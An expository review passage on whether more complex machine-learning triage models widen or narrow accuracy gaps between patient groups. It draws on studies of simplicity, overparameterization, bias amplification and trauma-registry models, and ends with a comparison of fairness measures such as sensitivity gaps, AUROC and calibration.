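*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies model bias without variance by assuming that a decision-maker knows the true average for every type of person. In its setup, an institution ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them. An applicant's true quality depends on features and not on group membership, but members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features that go with high quality. A rule is simple if it lumps different applicants together and gives them all their average score. Short decision trees and scores that ignore some of the features both do this.

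They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, on both the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. The proof splits up a set of applicants whom the simple rule ranks equally. In at least one such set, the rule must rank strong applicants from the disadvantaged group too low or weak applicants from the advantaged group too high, and separating them from the rest improves both measures.

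The most accurate rule is not necessarily the most equitable. In one of their examples, applicants are highly qualified only if they have two traits. Suppose that the groups are equally large, and that 90% of the advantaged group have the first trait and 80% the second, compared with 10% and 20% of the disadvantaged group. If the institution has places for 37% of applicants, a rule that uses both traits admits those who have both, and only 2.7% of them are from the disadvantaged group. A simpler rule that uses only the first trait would raise that share to 10%.

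By that measure, the simple rule looks fairer. But it has to choose at random among everyone with the first trait, so it admits only 74% of the highly qualified applicants in each group, while the full rule admits all of them. The corresponding measure in triage is sensitivity, which is higher for both groups under the full rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is about who gets the places, so it does not directly show whether complexity narrows gaps in undertriage.

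The second result applies more easily to triage. If a rule leaves out information, group membership becomes a useful substitute for it, but using group membership hurts the disadvantaged group. Suppose a triage score leaves out blood pressure, and low pressure is rarer among women. Adding sex would then make the score more accurate, but it would lower the predicted risk of a woman whose pressure is dangerously low. If the score already included blood pressure, adding sex would improve its accuracy less.

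Both results assume unlimited data. They also treat using fewer inputs and using a shallower tree as the same kind of simplification, so they cannot separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of extra information.

### Large models and shortcuts

Two years later, an experiment by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggested the opposite for very large neural networks, those with enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example perfectly. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Most blond people in the data were women, so a model could use signs of gender as a shortcut, which fails for blond men. The researchers gave extra weight to the small groups in training, then varied the width of the network.

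The smallest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. In networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly, average error fell but worst-group error rose above 60%. In a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually indicated the type of bird, the best smaller model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model that fitted the training data perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

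Sagawa and colleagues explain this in terms of how much a model has to memorise. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, so when those exceptions carry extra weight it has to learn the real signs. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the few exceptions one by one. It then makes no errors on the training data but fails on new patients or pictures that don't fit the shortcut.

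They tested the explanation on 3,000 artificial examples, where they controlled both the shortcut and the group sizes. Large models again had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best smaller model. Increasing model size no longer did harm when the researchers replaced the shortcut with random noise or made the groups equally large. It did harm only if the shortcut was at least as informative as the real signs.

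A trauma model could meet these conditions. Suppose falls from standing height often cause severe injuries in older patients but rarely in younger ones. If 90% of the records are from younger patients, such a fall is a good sign of minor injury in the data as a whole. A large enough model could rely on that pattern, memorise the older patients who are exceptions, and still miss a severe injury in a new older patient who has fallen.

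*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) later narrowed the finding. It varied the depth and width of several image and language networks without giving extra weight to small groups, and found that larger models did not increase worst-group error. Larger size often reduced that error if the networks had already been trained on another large dataset. On the bird pictures, a 152-layer network reduced it by about 18% compared with an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch showed no such gain.

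The two studies are compatible, since Sagawa and colleagues also found that worst-group error was high at every model size without extra weights. A small model did well on the exceptions only if its developers gave them extra weight, and in a large model that weighting could fail. Adding complexity may therefore undo a correction for imbalance that works in a simpler model.

Rare outcomes cause a related problem. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed models with far more parameters than training examples. They found that noise from examples of the common class comes to dominate the part of the model that should recognise the rare class. In triage the rare class is usually severe injury, so a very large model could become less sensitive to it even if patient groups did not differ.

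### Why easy patterns come first

Complexity also depends on how long a model trains, because many models start simple and become more flexible as training continues. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its total error fastest. The analysis splits the total error into a majority part and a minority part. If the minority part is small and varies little, early training is almost the same as training on the majority's data alone.

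Bachoc and colleagues prove that under these conditions each solution for the full data is close to one that fits only the majority. In an image task where the minority made up about 3% of the data, the parameters of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%. Yet getting from the majority-only solution to the full one took another 469 passes through the data, because so little error remained to guide the adjustments. A developer who stops training when progress seems to have ended can easily end up with the majority-only solution. They mention that the pattern persisted with XGBoost, the boosting program that Bakidou and colleagues used for trauma.

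In the blood-pressure example, the single cut-off misses 2.5 severe cases per 1,000 patients, so learning the second cut-off perfectly would raise overall accuracy only from 99.75% to 100%. A developer who stops adding trees once overall accuracy levels off could therefore stop before the model has learned the pattern for older patients.

Training can put a group at a disadvantage even if it is as large as the others. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined an easy image task (flowers or aquatic mammals) with a hard one (medium-sized mammals or carnivores) and treated the two as groups of equal size. They first trained a separate network on each group and recorded the difference in accuracy. Then they trained one network on both. It eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images the accuracy gap was larger than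 with separate networks.

Bell and Sagun divide the joint model's gap by the gap between the separate models and call a ratio above 1 amplification. The ratio depended on the type of network, the training time and the number of parameters. They also found amplified gaps between racial groups when models guessed age from faces, and between richer and poorer households when models recognised everyday objects. Which tasks were hard also depended on the model, and a simple measure of how much the images differed predicted difficulty poorly. For triage, this means auditing the training data cannot replace testing the finished model.

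Joint training can amplify a gap in this sense even when it helps the worse-off group. If separate models are 85% and 75% accurate for two groups and a joint model is 90% and 78% accurate, both groups gain but the gap grows from 10 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models raised the error in every group, because each model had fewer records to learn from. A small group may therefore be better off with a joint model, even if the gap is larger.

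### Looking for the best level of complexity

If too little and too much complexity can both hurt small groups, a level in between may be best. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for such a level in an image experiment in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. Unlike Bell and Sagun, they measured amplification by whether predictions differ between groups more than the labels do. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another have the positive label and a model predicts it for 65% and 35%, the model amplifies the difference.

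Hall and colleagues made artificial groups by inverting some images and set how strongly inversion correlated with the label. They then varied the depth and width of a neural network and the penalty that training places on large parameters (a stronger penalty makes the model less flexible). Bias amplification was high for the least flexible models, fell as flexibility increased, and rose again for the most flexible ones. They suggest that a less flexible model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a more flexible model can detect the label's real signs but also uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident.

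Amplification was lowest with a penalty almost three times as strong as the one that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy also rose with depth and width throughout the tested range. A developer who tunes for accuracy alone could therefore choose a model that is too flexible for fairness, although the experiment measured differences in predictions rather than gaps in sensitivity.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of such results, using Bell and Sagun's definition of amplification. Its model is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, fitted to random mixtures of the inputs. The number of mixtures stands in for the size of a neural network. The outcome depends largely on the number of inputs and the number of parameters per training record, together with the group sizes and the noise.

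A model with many parameters can amplify the gap between groups when there are more inputs than records. An intermediate penalty or training time may avoid this. Some gaps remain regardless of how many parameters the model has. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified networks cannot represent many of the functions that real ones can, so amplification may arise differently in practice.

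The first ratio is usually low in trauma registries. Bakidou and colleagues had 21 inputs and 47,357 patients, or about 2,250 patients per input. Even a group with 1% of the records would have about 23 patients per input. The ratio can be much higher with free text. Chen and colleagues' intensive-care model used the 10,000 most frequent words as inputs and trained on about 12,900 patients, of whom some 440 were Hispanic, or about 23 inputs per Hispanic patient. The model's error was nevertheless lowest in that group, so a high ratio is a warning sign but doesn't mean a group's error will be high. The model was also a logistic regression with a penalty that drops many inputs, which makes it much less flexible than the number of words suggests.

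### Tests on tables of records

Triage data are mostly tables of vital signs, ages and injuries, so experiments on tables are more relevant than those on images. Borza and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments, varying the complexity of gradient-boosted trees on three datasets about income, law-school graduates and crime in American communities. They allowed each tree one to eight levels of questions and each model one to 500 trees. For every combination, they also varied the mix of groups in the training data and measured the gaps between groups in AUROC, sensitivity and specificity.

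Gaps generally shrank as complexity rose. In a couple of cases they did not shrink significantly, but complexity did not appear to widen them in any case. On the income data, changing the mix of groups had little effect unless one group was almost absent, whereas added complexity reduced the gaps between men and women at nearly any mix. Overall accuracy also tended to improve, falling moderately only in the most complex models, which had 200 or more trees of at least five levels. Most of the reduction in gaps came before that point.

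These results favour complexity, but some of the improvement comes from starting with a model that has one tree and one question, which is simpler than anything a developer would use today and underfits more than many models would. The software Borza and colleagues used defaults to 100 trees of three levels, so the useful comparison is between that default and a larger model. They also weighted the training data so that both outcomes counted equally, which makes their task easier than finding rare severe injuries in unweighted data.

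Their experiments also included 48,612 intensive-care records, but for these they varied only the mix of patients, not the complexity of the trees. For both ethnicity and sex, the same group had the higher AUROC whatever the mix. Noise or model bias could explain this, and telling which would require varying the complexity.

An earlier comparison, *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), also favoured trees. On tabular data, tree ensembles did surprisingly well for the worst-off group, in practice matching neural networks trained with special methods for fairness or robustness. The trees' results also depended less on the exact settings. The study did not identify the cause. Better overall accuracy is the most likely one, but averaging many trees may also help by reducing variance, which would matter most for small groups.

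More recently, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compared how much rejected credit applicants in different groups would have to change to be accepted. Across five datasets, the gaps between groups were similar in size for logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. The study concludes that complexity does not by itself determine the size of these gaps. But five datasets is a small sample for ruling out a difference, and the study's measure is different from how often a model is wrong.

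### From these experiments to triage data

The harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in very large models is the least likely to occur in models trained on an ordinary trauma registry, because it depends on a model fitting every training record perfectly. Many registry inputs are coarse, such as yes-or-no entries for injured body regions or age split only at 55. Patients with identical entries will often have different outcomes, so no model can fit them all. The risk grows if developers add free text or continuous monitor readings, which can make nearly every patient's record unique.

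Hall and colleagues' results on images may also apply to triage. They saw bias amplification mainly when a model could recognise the group more easily than the outcome. An image model has to infer sex or age from pixels, but a triage record usually includes both, while severe injury is hard to recognise from a few observations. A model that is too simple to combine those observations is then likely to rely on age and sex.

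Noise is probably a larger part of the error in triage than in recognising birds or hair colour, since a person looking at a photograph can usually tell the right answer and an ambulance crew often can't. Where noise causes most of the error, flexible and simple models will have similar errors and similar gaps between groups. But a more flexible model can fit errors in the label more closely, and so widen the hidden gap in sensitivity to need.

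For a table of vital signs and injuries, moderate complexity is more likely to narrow gaps than to widen them, provided that severe injury looks different in the smaller group and that group has enough severe cases. The risk of widening gaps is greatest when the smaller group has only a handful of severe cases and they look much like those in other patients.

A developer can find out what is causing a gap between groups by fitting a simple model and a more flexible one to random halves of the training data and to all of it, then testing each version on the same held-out patients. If the gap shrinks when the model becomes more flexible, model bias was part of the cause. If it shrinks when the training data double, variance was part of the cause. If it stays the same in every version, the cause is probably missing inputs or the label, and further tuning is unlikely to close the gap. The developer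 should repeat each fit on several random samples, because a single comparison can easily mislead when the smaller group has few severe cases.

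## How much accuracy more complex triage models gain

A more flexible model is worth its risks to small groups only if it finds severely ill or injured patients whom a simpler one would miss. Published gains in accuracy range from none to very large, mostly because researchers have compared different things. Overall accuracy shows how much there is to gain, but not which patients benefit.

### A fair comparison

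To isolate the effect of flexibility on accuracy, a developer has to use the same patients, inputs and outcome for every model. A useful series starts with the score or checklist already in use, then moves to a logistic regression, a logistic regression with terms that combine inputs such as age and blood pressure, and boosted trees of increasing depth. If accuracy stops rising partway along the series, the more flexible models beyond that point are no more accurate on those data.

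Suppose a hospital goes straight from a five-input score to boosted trees that use 20 inputs. These are invented AUROCs for the models it could have built.

| | Five inputs | Twenty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 0.75 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.84, 0.05 comes from the extra inputs, 0.02 from fitting the weights to the hospital's own patients and only 0.02 from using a more flexible model. Flexibility adds nothing when the model has five inputs, but the hospital could easily credit it with the whole improvement.

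A 0.02 difference in AUROC is small but not trivial. If the scores of severe and non-severe patients follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.84 lowers undertriage from 18.2% to 15.4% at a false positive rate of 35%, so the model identifies 28 more of every 1,000 severe patients.

Developers of flexible models must also choose settings, such as the number and depth of trees. They should do this using only the training data, usually through cross-validation. The developer splits the data into five parts, fits the model to four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for checking. Choosing the settings that score best on the test patients tends to overstate accuracy, because some of the best score may be luck, especially if the developer tries many versions. The simpler models need the same care, or the comparison will exaggerate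 the flexible model's advantage. The test patients should come from a later period or another region, because a model fitted to patterns specific to one hospital will look more accurate on that hospital's records than it would elsewhere.

Undertriage rates are comparable only between models with the same overtriage rate. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* reports that, with the smallest American training sets, median undertriage was 70% for XGBoost and 43% for logistic regression, but their false positive rates were 8% and 45%. The models' thresholds were so far apart that the undertriage rates don't show which model ranked patients better.

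The AUROC does not depend on the choice of a single threshold because it covers all of them, including many that no ambulance service would use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also criticizes it for not reflecting calibration, changes in population or the unequal consequences of false positives and false negatives. It is therefore best to report the AUROC alongside calibration and the undertriage rate at one or two agreed levels of overtriage.

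### Why two earlier results are compatible

*Exploring the effectiveness of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning* (Adebayo, Bhuiyan and Ahmed, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and pooled ten of them. For predicting death, the mean AUROC was 0.895 for machine-learning models and 0.810 for conventional triage tools. The differences were similar for hospital admission (0.827 against 0.733) and critical care (0.861 against 0.780). Yet the 2021 simulation found no benefit from XGBoost over logistic regression.

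The review compared the best machine-learning model in each study with tools that often use very little information. One study compared XGBoost with the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. XGBoost predicted death within two days with an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.742 for the shock index and 0.858 for a version of the index that includes age. Most of the studies covered emergency patients in general, not only injured ones.

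Several of the reviewed studies also fitted a logistic regression, which allows a fairer comparison. Adebayo and colleagues list these AUROCs for four of them.

| Patients and outcome | Conventional score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135,470 emergency adults, critical care | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 52,037 emergency children, critical care | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
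| 460,865 American trauma patients, death | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10,967,518 South Korean emergency adults, critical care | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

In the first three studies, logistic regression improved on the conventional score by 0.06 to 0.10, and the neural network added only another 0.01 or 0.02. In the South Korean study, however, the neural network improved on logistic regression by about 0.07. The random forest in that study was also flexible but barely improved on logistic regression, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the network's lead. The network may have benefited more from the 11 million records, or the researchers may have tuned their own model more carefully than the others.

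In two studies, a conventional tool called TRISS predicted death more accurately than the neural networks, scoring 0.90 against 0.89 in one and 0.934 against 0.921 in the other. TRISS is a simple weighted formula, less flexible than a neural network, but it did better because it used the Injury Severity Score, which isn't available at triage.

The 2021 simulation removed that kind of advantage by giving both models the same four inputs: age and broad bands of blood pressure, breathing rate and consciousness. The researchers drew new training and test patients 1,000 times and compared the models on the same patients each time. With 12,500 Swedish training patients, median undertriage was 31.2% for logistic regression and 31.4% for XGBoost, with false positive rates of about 32% for both. With 71,429 American training patients, undertriage was 39.5% for logistic regression and 40.6% for XGBoost,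 with false positive rates of about 47% and 46%.

These inputs contained little information for a flexible model to use. In the American data, 97% of patients were in the normal band for blood pressure, 97% for breathing rate and 91% for consciousness. At least 84% must therefore have been normal on all three, and the only input that could differ among those patients was age.

The two results are compatible because the review mostly measured the benefit of more inputs and newly fitted weights, while the simulation measured the benefit of a more flexible model when the inputs were very coarse. Neither shows how much a more flexible model improves accuracy when crews record a dozen or more details about each patient.

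### Recent trauma models

The TraumaTriage App helps Dutch ambulance crews choose a hospital. According to the study protocol *Development and validation of a novel prediction model* (2019), field tools lose accuracy partly because they must be simple to use, and the app is meant to overcome that trade-off. Its first model was a logistic regression fitted to 4,950 patients. In a pilot, undertriage fell from 32% to 27% while the false positive rate stayed at about 20%.

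Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees. The model's 12 inputs include age, vital signs and the body regions where the crew suspects a serious injury. The researchers trained the model on 51,001 patients in one region and tested it on 29,737 in another, where the AUROC was 0.85. Undertriage was 14.8% at a false positive rate of 35% and 8.7% at 50%.

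The old model's undertriage was 11.2% at a false positive rate of 50% among the patients used to develop it. The new model does better, but it differs in method and training data, and the researchers report no logistic regression fitted to the new patients. Severely injured patients made up 8.8% of the old data and 2.4% of the new. The improvement therefore can't be credited to boosted trees. Fitting a logistic regression with the same 12 inputs to the same 51,001 patients would show how much the boosted trees contributed.

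The choice of test patients also had a large effect on undertriage. At a false positive rate of 35%, undertriage was 10.5% in the region where the researchers trained the model and 14.8% in the test region. That 4.3-point increase is larger than the 2.8-point benefit of a 0.02 gain in AUROC in the earlier calculation.

The new model misses half as many severe cases as the test region's ambulance crews, who missed 29.6%, but some of this apparent improvement comes from flagging more people. The crews' false positive rate was only 13.4%. With its false positive rate set to 35%, the model would find 136 more of the 920 severe cases than the crews did, and would send about 6,200 more patients without severe injuries to trauma centres, or about 46 for each additional severe case.

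More data and a more flexible model may not help much if the inputs carry limited information. In *Enhancing Performance of the National Field Triage Guidelines Using Machine Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost on 672,309 American patients, allowing 1,051 rounds of boosting and trees up to 14 levels deep. The 16 inputs were age, seven vital signs and eight types of injury. The AUROC was 0.755 on the training patients and 0.750 on 508,703 patients from a later year. The model had therefore overfitted very little, and it may have been close to the best accuracy possible with those inputs. Its AUROC isn't directly comparable with the Dutch one, because the American registry leaves out many patients with minor injuries, who are often the easiest to recognise.

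Chen, Qin and colleagues compared the model with three existing scores and the national guideline's main criteria, but not with a simpler model using the same 16 inputs. At a false positive rate of 50%, the model's sensitivity on the later patients was 79%, compared with 71% for the best existing score and 62% for the guideline criteria. The comparison is unfair to the criteria because they give a yes-or-no answer and flagged only 12% of patients, so their false positive rate can reach 50% only by flagging many other patients at random.

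The model undertriaged about 21% of severe cases. The researchers reported undertriage of 8% because they used the formula of the College's matrix method. A review, *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* (2026), gives undertriage of 7.8% and sensitivity of 79.4% together, although the two would add up to 100% under the usual definition.

Continuous signals could give flexible models more information than a single set of vital signs. *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* (Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 2,809 patients whom air-ambulance crews took to trauma centres in Pennsylvania. It summarised each two-minute stretch of signals, such as heart rhythm and oxygen saturation, as 1,625 numbers, and used boosted trees to predict whether the crew would give a lifesaving treatment soon afterwards. The AUROC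 was 0.81 per stretch. Per patient, undertriage was 21.3% at a false positive rate of 34.9%. Undertriage here means missing someone who received such a treatment, not someone with a high injury score.

This model is complex mainly in its inputs, since it uses only 100 rounds of boosting and trees three levels deep. The study tested it by cross-validation, not on patients from elsewhere. It also didn't compare the model with a logistic regression based on the latest vital signs, so it doesn't show whether 1,625 inputs predict better than five or six. The results varied greatly by treatment, with an AUROC of 0.91 for help with breathing but 0.58 for bleeding control, which is not much better than guessing. An overall figure can therefore hide poor performance on some of the injuries where speed matters most.

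### Emergency and intensive-care data

Flexible models also differ among themselves. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) compared six kinds on data from a Boston emergency department and from intensive-care units across the United States. Four were single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The other two, TabPFN and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on many other datasets, most of them artificial. Given labelled records from a new task, they can make predictions without further training.

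Brima and Atemkeng compared models on seven prediction tasks, including diagnosis, length of stay and where patients went after leaving the department. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each model that needed training and repeated each experiment ten times. They ranked the models by macro F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each possible outcome and then averages the results, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

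More elaborate models were not consistently better, and the best choice depended on the data. The foundation models had the best average ranks on the emergency data, though XGBoost and single trees were competitive. XGBoost ranked first on the intensive-care data. TabNet ranked low on both and took the longest to train. All the models generally performed worse as the outcomes became more imbalanced.

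The researchers did not include logistic regression in the comparison, so these results can't show how much any of the six models gains over a simple one. Even the single trees may not be simple, because the researchers allowed up to 32 levels. For the emergency tasks, they also summarised vital signs from the whole visit, including measurements a triage nurse would not yet have. The rankings are useful for choosing between flexible models but are weaker evidence of accuracy at the moment of triage.

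### Missing data and a different population

Major incidents such as terrorist attacks call for triage tools that work quickly and on unfamiliar kinds of injury. In *Triage in major incidents*, Xu, Malik and colleagues (2023) developed two such tools, using ordinary British trauma patients as stand-ins for victims. They fitted logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models to different combinations of 13 inputs. The models predicted whether a patient needed a time-critical treatment, such as surgery within four hours to stop bleeding.

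The researchers chose a decision tree for use on paper at the scene, based on whether the patient can breathe unaided, can obey commands and has a chest injury. They chose an XGBoost model for use on a phone or tablet, which also takes into account whether the injury is blunt or penetrating.

| | Decision tree, three inputs | XGBoost, four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| False positive rate | 26.1% | 26.9% |
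| Overtriage (1 minus positive predictive value) | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| AUROC | 0.782 | 0.817 |

XGBoost found about five more of every 100 urgent patients than the other model, with nearly the same false positive rate. But it also had more information, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from its flexibility. Both models were chosen from 456 that had beaten every existing tool on the same test records. Selecting them this way makes their results look better than they are, though probably only slightly with 57,979 test patients.

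Xu and colleagues then tested the XGBoost model on 5,956 patients from a British military registry. Their median age was 24, compared with 64 in the training data, and 82% had penetrating injuries, compared with 3%. Sensitivity rose from 77.9% to 97.6%, but the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.778, which means the model was worse at ranking patients. Sensitivity probably rose because the threshold chosen for civilians flagged a much larger share of the military patients. That would be expected if the model treats a penetrating injury as a sign of danger, because most of these patients had one.

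The comparison with an existing military checklist supports this explanation. Among patients with enough data for both tools, the model's sensitivity was 97% and the checklist's was 80%. For every 100 urgent patients, the model found 17 more but also flagged about 65 more people who did not need urgent treatment. In an attack with hundreds of casualties, these extra false alarms could overwhelm the surgeons whom the tool is meant to direct.

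Missing data make the result harder to interpret. The score for obeying commands was unavailable for 34% of the military patients. The registry usually records only a total consciousness score, and the researchers could work out this part only if the total was perfect. The missing scores were therefore concentrated among patients who were less than fully conscious or had no score at all.

When an input is missing, XGBoost can still make a prediction by sending the patient down a default branch of each tree. It normally learns the best default from incomplete training records, but Xu and colleagues had excluded those records, so the defaults had no basis in the data. If the defaults sent patients with a missing score down the same branches as patients with an abnormal one, the model would have flagged many urgent patients just because their score was missing.

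The decision tree could not handle missing data, so the researchers did not test it on the military patients. There is therefore less evidence for this simpler tool, even though a medic at the scene could usually answer its three questions. Gulickx and colleagues chose boosted trees partly because these models accept incomplete records, and their training data included such records. But the team cautions that accuracy may suffer if the pattern of missing data changes once crews use the app.

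### Practical costs of complexity

The largest drawback of more complex models may be how much data they need. In the American part of the 2021 simulation, logistic regression gave stable results with about 1,800 training patients, while XGBoost needed about 71,000. A small trauma system cannot collect that many quickly. To use a complex model, it may have to import one from elsewhere and risk that its own patients differ from those the model was trained on.

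Each extra input also takes time to collect and judge. In the Dutch study, trained assistants read the crews' notes afterwards to decide which body regions had a suspected serious injury. In practice, the crews would make that judgement at the scene, and the model's accuracy would depend on how well they did it. Computing time matters much less. Brima and Atemkeng's single trees trained in seconds, and even a slow model needs retraining only occasionally.

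A flexible model is also harder to check by reading it. Kamal, Talbert and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained random forests and XGBoost on a large trauma-triage dataset and compared explanations of their predictions. Each method's explanations remained stable when the researchers altered the training data. The two methods were similarly accurate, but their explanations differed, which suggests that they used the inputs differently.

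Some of that difference may be harmless. If low blood pressure and a fast pulse often occur together, a model that relies on blood pressure and one that relies on pulse can flag mostly the same people. But the models could disagree about a patient who has only one of these signs, such as an older person whose medication keeps the pulse slow.

Kamal and colleagues propose choosing a model in two steps, first by accuracy and then by how well its reasoning matches clinical guidelines. Their method, MEDAL, could help catch a model that depends on an irrelevant input. But guidelines are imperfect. Gulickx and colleagues cite a sensitivity of only 36% for the Dutch field criteria, which derive from the American ones. A model that departs from guidelines may be using a sign of severe injury that they miss, so clinicians should examine the cases where the two differ before rejecting the model.

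## Measuring gaps between groups

Developers have to compare a model's errors group by group to find out which patients it misses. They can use several measures for this, but the measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and all of them are imprecise for small groups.

In an invented hospital, group A has 4,500 patients, 450 of them severely injured, and group B has 1,000 patients, 50 of them severely injured. A model flags 405 of the severely injured patients in group A and 40 of those in group B. It also flags 1,215 of the other patients in group A and 190 of those in group B.

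### Errors at one threshold

In the table below, *s* is a group's sensitivity, *f* is its false positive rate, and *r* is the share of all the group's patients that the model flags.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for a patient | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap | *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> | How much likelier the model is to find a severe injury in group A | 90% − 80% = 10 points |
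| False positive rate gap | *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub> | How much likelier a patient without a severe injury is to get a needless alert in group A | 30% − 20% = 10 points |
| Equalized odds | *s*<sub>A</sub> = *s*<sub>B</sub> and *f*<sub>A</sub> = *f*<sub>B</sub> | Equally injured patients have the same chance of a flag in both groups | Not met |
| Average absolute odds difference | Half the sum of the two gaps, ignoring their signs | How far, on average, the chance of a flag depends on the group | 10 points |
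| Demographic parity | *r*<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>B</sub> | A random patient from either group has the same chance of a flag, however common severe injury is in each group | Not met (36% and 23%) |
| Worst-group sensitivity | The smallest *s* | A severely injured patient's chance of a flag in the group where it is lowest | 80% |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds and a weaker criterion, equal opportunity. In triage, equal opportunity means equal sensitivity across groups. It addresses the more dangerous error, missing urgent patients, but a model can meet it while flagging nearly everyone in one group, so false positive rates still matter.

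The average absolute odds difference is convenient for ranking models, but it gives a point of undertriage the same weight as a point of false positives. If the sensitivity gap fell to zero and the false positive gap doubled to 20 points, the measure would stay at 10, even though the model would be much safer for group B.

Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of patients in each group, rarely suits triage. The share flagged is *r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of patients who are severely injured, *s* is the model's sensitivity and *f* is its false-positive rate. If *p* is 10% in group A and 5% in group B, a perfect model would flag 10% of group A and 5% of group B, and so would fail the test. A large difference in *r* is still worth investigating if there is reason to think clinicians missed severe injuries in group B, because the labels would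 then understate *p* for that group.

Worst-group sensitivity does not improve when a developer closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In the example, a developer could equalise sensitivity by making the model miss 45 additional severe cases in group A. Worst-group sensitivity would stay at 80%, because the model would detect no more severe cases in group B.

### Why equal AUROC can hide unequal undertriage

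AUROC and calibration can differ between groups too. A group's AUROC compares its severe cases only with its own non-severe cases. Calibration by group means that among patients in group *g* with predicted risk *x*, a share *x* are severely injured:

P(severe | predicted risk = *x*, group = *g*) = *x*.

This means that among patients with a predicted risk of 7%, 7 in 100 have severe injuries, whichever group they belong to.

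Suppose groups A and B are equally large, 10% of patients in group A and 5% in group B are severely injured, and severe injury looks the same in both. The scores of severe and non-severe patients follow bell curves that are equally far apart in each group. Two models predict risk as well as their inputs allow, but only one uses group membership as an input. The hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 7%.

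| | Group as an input: A | Group as an input: B | No group input: A | No group input: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Undertriage rate | 16% | 33% | 23% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 34% | 17% | 26% | 26% |
| Actual risk at a predicted 7% | 7% | 7% | 9.3% | 4.7% |

The AUROC is the same in all four columns because it compares patients only with others in their own group. The model that uses group membership lowers the predicted risk of everyone in group B, since severe injury is rarer there. That leaves the order within group B unchanged, but it pushes more of the group's severe cases below the threshold.

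With 1,000 patients in each group, a model without the group input would find about five more severe cases in group B and about six fewer in group A, and would flag 14 more patients in total. Equalizing undertriage therefore worsens overall performance only slightly in this example, but it changes which patients the model misses.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn that comparing AUROCs between groups can mislead for this reason. They also compute a cross-group AUROC, the probability that a severe case in one group ranks above a non-severe case in the others. For the model with the group input, that probability is 0.91 for severe cases in group A and 0.73 for those in group B. The gap matters when patients from both groups compete for the same trauma team.

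A well-calibrated model can also predict poorly. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that a model which gives every patient their group's average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between patients in the same group. They argue for checking both calibration and how well the model separates severe from non-severe cases in every group.

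*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care. After the researchers retrained it on data from Stanford, average predicted risk came closest to the actual death rate among Black patients, yet the model was worst at telling which of them would die. The estimate is shaky because only 354 of the 6,407 stays in the whole Stanford dataset were by Black patients, about 33 of those stays ended in death, and the test set held only part of these.

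The same model had an overall AUROC of 0.87 and an accuracy of 91%, but at its threshold it identified only 18% of the patients who died. A triage model with the same sensitivity would miss more than four out of five severe cases, and readers couldn't tell this from its AUROC or accuracy.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Neither model in the table combines calibration by group with equal error rates. More data would not help, because the conflict is arithmetical.

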